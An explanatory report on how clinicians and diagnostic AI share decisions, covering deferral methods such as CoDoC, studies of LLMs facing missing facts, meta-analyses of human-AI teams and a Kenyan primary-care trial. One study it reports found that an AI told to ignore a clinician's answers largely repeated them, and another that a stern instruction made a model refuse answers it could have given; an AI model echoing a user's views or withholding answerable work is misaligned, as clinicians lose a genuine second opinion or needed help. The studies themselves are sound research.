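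Mozannar and Sontag's training method treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. For example, a simplified model might assume that each breathless patient has exactly one of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. It divides 100% among the three diseases and handing over, then chooses the disease with the largest share unless the share for handing over is at least as large. For each past case, training rewards the model for the share it gave to the correct disease. If the doctor was right about that patient, training also rewards the share given to handing over.

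For a group of patients who look alike to the model, the best shares are proportional to how often each option was right. Suppose 60% of the group had pneumonia, 30% heart failure and 10% COPD, and doctors were right about 75% of them. These numbers add up to 175%, so dividing each by 1.75 gives shares of about 34% for pneumonia, 17% for heart failure, 6% for COPD and 43% for handing over. Handing over correctly gets the largest share, because the doctors were right more often than a model that always answered "pneumonia". If the doctors had been right about only half of these patients, pneumonia would have had the largest share.

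### An example with three score bands

In this invented example, a model scores 1,000 patients for a disease. Researchers sort the patients into three bands by score and count the model's and the clinicians' errors in each band.

| Score | Patients | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Who should decide | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 7 (1%) | 28 (4%) | Model | 7 |
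| Middle | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) | Clinician | 20 |
| High | 100 | 5 (5%) | 6 (6%) | Model | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 52 | 54 | | 32 |

The model alone makes 52 errors in 1,000 cases and the clinicians alone make 54, but handing only the middle band to the clinicians leaves 32. The clinicians then read 200 cases and prevent 20 errors, or one for every ten cases they read. This is worthwhile if preventing one error matters more than the effort of reading ten cases.

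Chow's rule could do slightly worse here. If abstaining were treated as 4% as bad as an error, the software would also hand over the high band, since the model errs on 5% of it. The clinicians would then read 100 more cases, and there would be one more error. The gain also depends on clinicians doing better than the model in the middle band. If they erred on 20% of it, as the model does, handing it over would take up their time without preventing errors.

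Even the best rule that uses only the score leaves much room for improvement. If the model's errors and the clinicians' errors in the middle band were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 4 of the 200 patients. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe could reduce the errors in that band from 20 to 4. A rule that uses only the score cannot do this because the score does not show which patients within a band the clinicians will get wrong.

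The decision about the high band is also uncertain, since it depends on a difference of one error (5 against 6). Data from another 100 patients could easily reverse the order.

### How CoDoC works

Small numbers of cases are a common problem in medicine, especially in screening, where few people have the disease. Researchers at Google designed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) partly to deal with this, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model without changing it. This is useful because hospitals usually can't modify commercial models, either because the manufacturer keeps the details secret or because a regulator approved the model in a fixed form.

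The method has five steps:

1. Researchers collect three items for each of a set of past cases: the model's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading, and the correct answer from a biopsy or laboratory test. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, a few hundred cases are typically enough, and CoDoC doesn't need the images themselves.
2. They choose the score above which the model's answer counts as "disease", and decide how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.
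3. CoDoC estimates how often each score occurs among patients with and without the disease, and among those whom the clinician flagged and cleared. It smooths these estimates, so that a patient with a score of 0.43 also counts a little towards the estimates for 0.42 and 0.44. The researchers use a separate set of cases to decide how much smoothing works best.
4. CoDoC calculates the advantage of handing over at each score. Where the model's answer is "no disease", a clinician can help by catching the disease and do harm by raising false alarms. Where the model's answer is "disease", she can help by clearing healthy people and do harm by missing the disease.
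5. CoDoC hands over the scores at which the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, which typically form a range in the middle. When a new patient's score falls in this range, a clinician reads the image without seeing the model's output. Otherwise, the model's answer stands.

An older method tries many possible ranges and keeps the one that would have worked best on the past cases. With few cases, many ranges tie for best, and there is no good way to choose between them. The smoothing breaks these ties. Dvijotham and colleagues found that both methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but that CoDoC did better on new cases when the past cases included only 26 cancers.

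### CoDoC's results

The largest test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers counted a cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months, which partly explains why the sensitivities look low.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
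| First human reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, handing over to that process | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC would have reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, with the model alone deciding about two-thirds of the cases. Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction in false positives at 25%, although it is about a fifth when calculated from the specificities in the table. They also estimate that 41 women in every 1,000 would have had to come back for more tests, instead of 48.

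A weak model can still be useful if most of its errors occur at certain scores. In a test with a different model and mammograms from New York, the model alone had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%, compared with 96.7% and 84.5% for radiologists. CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity and raised the specificity to 90.9%, with radiologists reading fewer than half of the cases. But the test included only about 30 cancers, so each missed cancer lowered the sensitivity by about three percentage points.

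In the tuberculosis results, handing cases over with CoDoC did not improve the two strongest of five commercial systems. The researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half of them for the test. The X-ray helps to decide who needs a more expensive laboratory test. The five systems and a group of three radiologists had read the images independently, and all five systems were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved the three weaker systems, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, with a radiologist reading about one X-ray in three or four.

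To find out whether a better rule could have improved those two systems, the researchers trained CoDoC on the same cases they would test it on and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores to hand over. Even with this advantage, it produced almost no improvement, so no rule based only on these systems' scores would have helped much. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before paying radiologists to review a system's doubtful ones.

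CoDoC also worked fairly well under some changed conditions. When the researchers moved the first mammography model to a new group of American patients, the model's accuracy dropped. They retrained only the part that decides when to hand over, and the combination did better than either the model or the radiologists alone. Retraining with just 40 local cases brought some improvement. In the English data, CoDoC handed over more women aged over 70, for whom the model raised too many false alarms, without being given their ages. It made up for much of the model's weakness in this group but did not do better than the human reader.

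All of these results are retrospective. The researchers looked up what clinicians had decided years earlier, and no clinician received a case from CoDoC. They assumed that clinicians would have made the same decisions after a handover, but a radiologist who knows that the software's result was doubtful may read the case differently. The correct answers also covered only the disease that each system looks for, so if a radiologist checking an X-ray for tuberculosis noticed a tumour, the comparison would not count it.

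### Handing over with or without advice

CoDoC hides the model's output from the clinician after a handover, but the output might sometimes help. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) let their system choose whether the model decides, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides with the model's advice. They looked for 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, in 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without advice.

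The model alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with advice 92.3%. The three-way system reached 97.5% accuracy while sending 38% of the decisions to radiologists. A version without the option of showing advice reached 92.0%.

This gain is surprisingly large, given that the best system did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding. It had therefore learned which findings to leave to whom, not which patients were difficult. A hospital could write such a rule on a single page. But the dataset is small, and because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers had to pool their readings and treat them as one radiologist's. They got similar results on two larger datasets, but there they had to simulate both the model's answers and the radiologists' readings with advice. Other researchers should repeat the result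 before anyone relies on it.

### When clinicians' accuracy changes

The methods described so far treat the clinician's accuracy as fixed, but it can vary even within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Their system therefore uses the clinician's current chance of being right. It learns how accuracy tends to change over a working session and takes into account whether the clinician was right about the cases it recently sent her.

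The researchers tested this on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy followed a published pattern of fatigue over a working week. The average AUROC across 14 findings was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for ordinary learning to defer. The system sent the radiologist fewer cases as fatigue increased. But the researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain with real radiologists would probably be smaller.

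Such a system would need quick feedback on whether the clinician was right, but a biopsy result can take days. The delay may not matter much, because in a separate experiment with everyday photographs, withholding this feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. The typical pattern of fatigue was informative enough. Feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely hands over cases can't detect when the clinician has recovered, and that a hospital could misuse the records to monitor its staff. Giving tired radiologists breaks would be simpler than using such a system.

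The handover rule can affect accuracy by changing the mix of cases a clinician sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three kinds of system on chest X-rays, of which only 3.2% showed a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). When the systems handed over 10% of the images, they handed over 38% to 48% of those with a pneumothorax, because the imbalance in the training data had affected which cases they chose. If 32 of 1,000 images show a pneumothorax and the system hands over 100 images, including 15 of those 32, the condition is nearly five times as common in the radiologist's queue as in the full set. It is good that the radiologist sees more of the dangerous cases, but her usual error rate may no longer apply.

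The researchers then tested how people respond to a lopsided queue by asking 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones. When 90% of the pictures showed smooth galaxies, participants recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% when the mix was even and 79% when only 10% were smooth. They also recognised a smaller share of the non-smooth galaxies when those were more common. This may be because people expect a reasonable mix and start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row.

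Radiologists may not react the same way, since they are used to most images being normal. Research on baggage screening and mammography has found the opposite problem, that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Either way, clinicians may not be as accurate on the cases a system selects as they were on the full range of patients, so a hospital needs to measure their accuracy again after the system is in use.

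### Asking for a missing fact

A system can be uncertain because it lacks a fact or because it can't interpret the facts it has, and only the second problem necessarily calls for a doctor. Suppose the software can't determine whether the 78-year-old woman has heart failure because nobody has entered the result of a blood test for strain on the heart. If it hands the case over, the doctor will lack the result too, and will have to work through the whole case to discover that. If the software requests the result instead, a nurse can enter it in a few seconds. But if the software is uncertain because old scarring on her X-ray looks like an infection, another blood test may not help, and someone who can recognise the scarring should look at the image.

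Asking for a fact is also only worthwhile if the answer could change the decision. A simple example is CHADS₂, a stroke risk score for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. If the 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation and definitely has heart failure, she already has two points, so she is at high risk whether or not she has diabetes. If the software has only her age, it can't determine whether she is at high risk, because her total could be anything from one to six.

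In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) used 16 scores of this kind to test whether LLMs can recognise the difference. They wrote 94 short cases, some complete and some with facts missing, and asked eight models whether each patient met a criterion, such as high risk of stroke. The models could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". The researchers tested each model only on the scores it had already explained correctly, so that its mistakes could not be due to ignorance of the rules.

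The models were right 93% to 100% of the time with complete information, and 80% to 100% of the time when facts were missing but could not have changed the answer. When the missing facts did matter, accuracy ranged from 64% for Llama 4 Maverick to 11% for GPT-5.2, and the models often gave a definite answer where none was possible. In a version of the test where the models were told to reason step by step, they made 102 of their 125 mistakes by filling in a missing fact with a plausible value. For example, a model might assume that a patient had never had a stroke because the case didn't mention one.

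A stern instruction to answer only when very sure raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 64% to 86% when the missing facts mattered, but lowered it from 81% to 62% when they didn't. The model had become more reluctant to answer in general, without getting better at recognising when it had enough information. Asking the models to check their own answers did not solve the problem either.

Newer models may do better, but a hospital doesn't need to wait for them to do this task. A few lines of ordinary code can add up the lowest and highest possible totals and check whether both fall on the same side of the threshold. Watanabe and colleagues did not test doctors because they considered the task simple enough for a perfect score. But a busy doctor might also take a missing fact to mean "no", so it is unclear how much better clinicians would do.

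### Decide, ask or defer?

Most diagnoses have no formula for whether the information is sufficient, so an LLM has to judge this itself. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how three models do this on 50 synthetic cases covering 49 diseases. They showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts in each case, making 200 situations, but did not tell them how many facts remained. In each situation, the model had to give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. A model that asked picked one question from a list and then had to diagnose or defer.

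The three models disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the facts available, they disagreed in 37 of 50 cases. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of these complete cases, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in half of them, although there was none left. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini. Some of the differences may come from the set-up, because the researchers switched off GPT-5.6 Terra's step-by-step reasoning but used default settings for the other two models.

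Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions by comparing the facts it requested with facts chosen at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving a fact it had requested, compared with 57% after a random fact. Of those diagnoses, 65% were correct after a requested fact and 67% after a random one. The requested facts may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but they did not clearly make it more accurate. These numbers come from 105 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

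The option to ask did not improve decisions overall either. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones in the 200 situations. With the options of asking and deferring, it made 78 correct diagnoses and 30 wrong ones. It avoided some of its earlier mistakes but made new ones, and it gave up many diagnoses it would have got right.

The cases specified a correct diagnosis but not a correct action, so the study can't establish which model behaved best. Deferring may have been sensible in many cases. Still, a hospital that simply tells an LLM to defer when unsure adopts a policy it hasn't chosen, and that policy could change when it switches models. It would be safer to measure how often the model and the clinicians are right on the hospital's own patients, both when the model decides and when it defers, as CoDoC does with scores.

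### Errors that a handover rule misses

This kind of measurement is hardest for rare diseases. If a model has made no mistakes on 30 patients with a disease, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. A hospital that sees three such patients a year would need a decade to collect 30 cases, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. Smoothing helps when patients with similar scores have similar diseases, but a rare disease may have little in common with the others.

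Patients unlike any in the training data are a problem even when the disease is common. CoDoC could adapt to a new hospital using 40 cases from it because many of the hospital's patients differed from the original ones in similar ways, but it could not have adapted to one unusual patient. If the 78-year-old woman has breathed in smoke but gets a high score for heart failure, a rule based on scores would keep the model's answer. Software can also check how far a patient's data differ from the training data, but it could miss her because her blood results and X-ray may look ordinary.

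Errors made with high confidence are the hardest to find, because no clinician looks at those cases. In the three-band example, the model still makes 12 errors in the bands it keeps. A hospital could ask a clinician to check a random sample, but a 5% sample of the 700 patients with low scores would include only 35 cases, and she would have to check about 100, on average, to find one error.

Checking a model's predictions can't help if the answers used to check them are misleading. A handover rule trained on the records in which intensive care made asthma look harmless would treat the low-risk predictions as correct and leave those patients with the model. Someone who knows about the intensive care has to add asthma to the list of cases that always go to a doctor.

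## Do clinicians using a system do better than either alone?

A handover rule such as CoDoC's sends each case either to the model or to a clinician. In most decision support, the system instead gives advice on every case, and the clinician considers it and decides. People who say this arrangement works may mean that clinicians do better with the system than without it, or that the two together do better than either alone.

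In 2009 Charles Friedman, an American researcher in medical informatics, proposed a "fundamental theorem" for his field, which holds that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an editorial in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, presents the theorem as the claim that a human and a computer together outperform either alone. The two versions are easy to confuse, but the second is much harder to satisfy because the pair also has to outperform the computer alone.

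*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that show the difference. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds in photographs. They saw an AI's answer and sometimes a note on how accurate the AI was for cases of that kind. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
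|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of its answers. In the bird task, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementarity.

The right comparison depends on the decision to be made. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. That is the right question for a hospital that is considering buying a tool and will have its doctors decide every case anyway. But the comparison can't show whether a doctor should decide every case, because doctors make the decisions both with and without AI.

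### The average result across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

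People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, working with AI would add about 6 points to a person's score, but the pair would still score about 2 points lower than the better of the two alone.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI did, the pair fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, whereas people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, also cannot tell when the AI is right about a review.

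These averages combine very different experiments. Many participants were students or people recruited online, and only about 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair, because when people and AI are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher in a given experiment. This makes the "better of the two" look slightly better than it is, but the effect is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54.

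Most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. Results were better for tasks that involved writing or creating something, averaging 0.19 above the better of the person or the AI alone, although that figure could be due to chance. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* provides a medical example. In this study at one hospital, thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of texts explaining end-of-life care in intensive care for invented scenarios. An estimated 85% of the ratings were high when a physician had revised an AI's draft, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for the AI's unrevised texts. Revising a draft may suit people better than deciding whether to accept an AI's answer, because the physician can keep the good sentences and change the rest.

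Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Pairs did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which is encouraging for handover rules, but this finding was exploratory.

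Reviews of medical studies have found similar results. A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that the review found AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both of their members less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the case on to the other. Medical Economics quotes the review as concluding that the teams outperformed neither the AI alone nor the better of the two members, though some teams can still beat both members even if the average team does not. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone.

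Individual studies, read on their own, can give a more favourable impression. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most reported benefits for the team, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

### How radiologists combine advice with their own reading

A radiologist and a good model should be able to complement each other, since she can read the patient's history and the model may detect patterns in the image that she misses. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by asking professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

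Having the patients' histories made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident but reduced it when the AI was uncertain, so on average the predictions did not help.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence. Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients like the one a radiologist is examining have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. The AI's output is equally strong evidence of pneumonia.

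If the AI has picked up something the radiologist did not see, she should multiply the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, or a probability of 80%. One mistake is to give the AI too little weight, for example by only doubling the odds, which gives 57%.

But the AI may be responding to the same shadow, in which case its output adds nothing and the probability should stay at 40%. The other mistake is to overlook this and treat the output as independent evidence, which raises the radiologist's estimate to 80% by counting the same shadow twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but make this one worse.

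Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases are best given to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's advice. Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* reports that in a later analysis of the group's data, the effect of the AI varied from one radiologist to another for reasons the researchers could not fully explain, and the AI made some readings less accurate. A hospital therefore can't assume that its radiologists will respond like the average one.

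### An LLM as a teammate

At first, doctors made no better use of LLMs than of a bare probability, even though LLMs can explain their reasoning and answer questions about it. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors working through written cases had a median score of 74% with ordinary reference sources. Doctors who could also use GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Epocrates.

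One possible explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use the tool. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a colleague. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and invited the clinician to discuss it.

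Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked on up to six written cases in an hour. They were randomly assigned to see the AI's opinion either before forming their own or only after writing down their answers. Physicians who did not know the source of the answers graded them on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

The clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second. Without the AI, clinicians averaged 75%, based on the answers the second group wrote before seeing its opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%. The redesigned tool clearly helped the clinicians, but there was no sign that they improved on the AI. There was also no clear sign that they did worse than the AI, since a gap this small could be due to chance and the AI's score came from only 30 answers to the same six cases.

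Everett and colleagues credit the design for the improvement since 2024, because the cases and the marking scheme were the same and the AI alone scored about as well as before. That is plausible, but the share of physicians who had never used generative AI was also lower, at 8% compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The order made no clear difference to the overall score, but clinicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. They may have relied more on its answer rather than reasoned better. The AI was more accurate than unaided clinicians, so relying on it more would have raised their scores on average, but would have done harm in cases where it was wrong. Even in the group that saw the AI second, clinicians' scores for these decisions fell in 12 cases after they read its opinion and rose in 52.

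Going second also affected the AI, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the clinician's answers when forming its own opinion. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, and in 3% when the AI had. A doctor who asks for a second opinion from an AI that has seen their answers may take its agreement as confirmation when it is partly repeating them. The easiest remedy would be for the software to get the AI's opinion before showing it the doctor's.

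Another approach is to keep the opinions separate and combine them by calculation. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which mixed groups of people and AI models gave the best diagnoses. Keeping the opinions separate prevents members from swaying one another, but the approach requires several opinions on each patient. The study used written cases and did not cover treatment.

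### The trial in Kenyan clinics

A tool that improves answers to written cases may still do little for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult, the LLM tool with green, yellow and red alerts, helped patients at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinicians there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often have no doctor to consult.

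NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. She finds the advice helpful about half the time, and the rest is seldom wrong.

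The trial ran from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to use the same record software with the tool switched off. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who had learned something from the tool would still know it when treating patients in the comparison group. In this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, each officer's patients form a cluster.

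The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis covered 9,347. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

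Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and officers with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Some of this improvement may be in the writing rather than the care, since officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Several measures of care itself showed no clear change, including correct antibiotic use in patients with fever and the treatment of high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost to run.

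Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the tool may have reduced failures.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. They were 102/4,591 with the tool and 94/4,560 without it. This gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the tool. The 0.77 figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between clinical officers.

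By chance, the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool varied widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Treatment may fail more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker. If those clinics supplied more of the patients seen with the tool, the raw total will make the tool look worse than it is. The invented example below has two clinics.

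| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 fail (3.0%) | 8 of 200 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 fail (1.0%) | 12 of 800 fail (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 fail (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 fail (2.0%) |

The tool does better at each clinic and worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

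Differences between officers could have a similar effect. If a few officers in the tool group had unusually many failures, the raw total would count them all against the tool, while the model would attribute some to those officers. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why their result reversed, so the uneven clinics are a likely but unconfirmed reason.

The adjusted result is the better guide to the tool's effect, and it was part of the main analysis, so the researchers did not add it after seeing a disappointing result. But it is uncertain, with a confidence interval running from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate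 towards the overall average.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. According to NPR, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The tool group had eight more patients with treatment failure than the comparison group, but NPR reports a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant, which readers could mistake for a lower count.

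Other factors could have shifted such a close result. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other, and don't know how many of them got worse. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and Penda already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

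The trial found no harm from the tool. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital, but these numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

### An audit of 1,000 red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, which warn of critical problems. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

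The panel thought the officers had responded justifiably in only 284 cases. Officers ignored the advice 232 times, so at least 484 of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified came from officers who had followed at least part of it. The most likely explanation is that the panel wanted them to follow more of it.

If the panel was right, officers often had good advice on the screen and used only some of it, which could help explain why better advice did not clearly lead to better outcomes. But the panel was judging from records. An officer may have skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, or because something she saw in the room made it unnecessary. The audit also covered only cases where the tool had raised an alarm, so it can't show how often the tool gave a serious mistake a green tick.

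### Would physicians make better AI worse?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that autonomous AI will probably provide better care than physicians aided by AI. Two of them have a financial interest in the question. According to *Medical Economics*, Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI.

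Their argument has four steps:

1. LLMs already match or outperform physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians may lose skills by relying on it.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
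4. Physicians who check the AI's work are therefore likely to make care worse. AI that works without them could be ready for some, "maybe many", workflows by 2030.

The third step is crucial because without it physicians could use the better AI and improve further. The main evidence for it is the analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. Arithmetic also supports it, since a physician who overrides an AI's yes-or-no answers improves accuracy only if she is right in more than half of her overrides. Suppose an AI is correct for 990 of 1,000 patients, and she overrides it for 30, including all 10 for whom it was wrong. She corrects 10 answers but makes 20 correct ones wrong, so the total falls to 980. The more accurate the AI becomes, the harder it is to correct its remaining errors without changing a larger number of correct answers.

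But some errors do far more harm than others, which a simple count of errors doesn't reflect. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

Most of the evidence also comes from settings in which a person sees the AI's output and then makes the final decision. It does not show that care gets worse when a physician takes only the cases that the AI handles badly, or supplies a fact that the AI lacks. Emanuel and his co-authors point to chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best teams of people and AI by 2017. But in chess both partners can see the whole board, whereas a physician may know that a patient has stopped taking her tablets when the AI does not.

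How far physicians using AI fall short of AI alone also depends on the tool's design. According to Epocrates, the essay cites the 2024 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a different way of working narrowed that gap to a few points on the same cases. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and suggests that the two work best together there. Agarwal's experiment casts doubt even on that, since the AI's predictions did not help the radiologists on average.

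The first step has a different weakness, acknowledged in the paper: most of the studies behind it used simulated cases. One exception cited is a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial is good evidence that AI can do a narrow task with a clear target and frequent blood sugar readings, but it is little evidence that AI can work out why someone is breathless.

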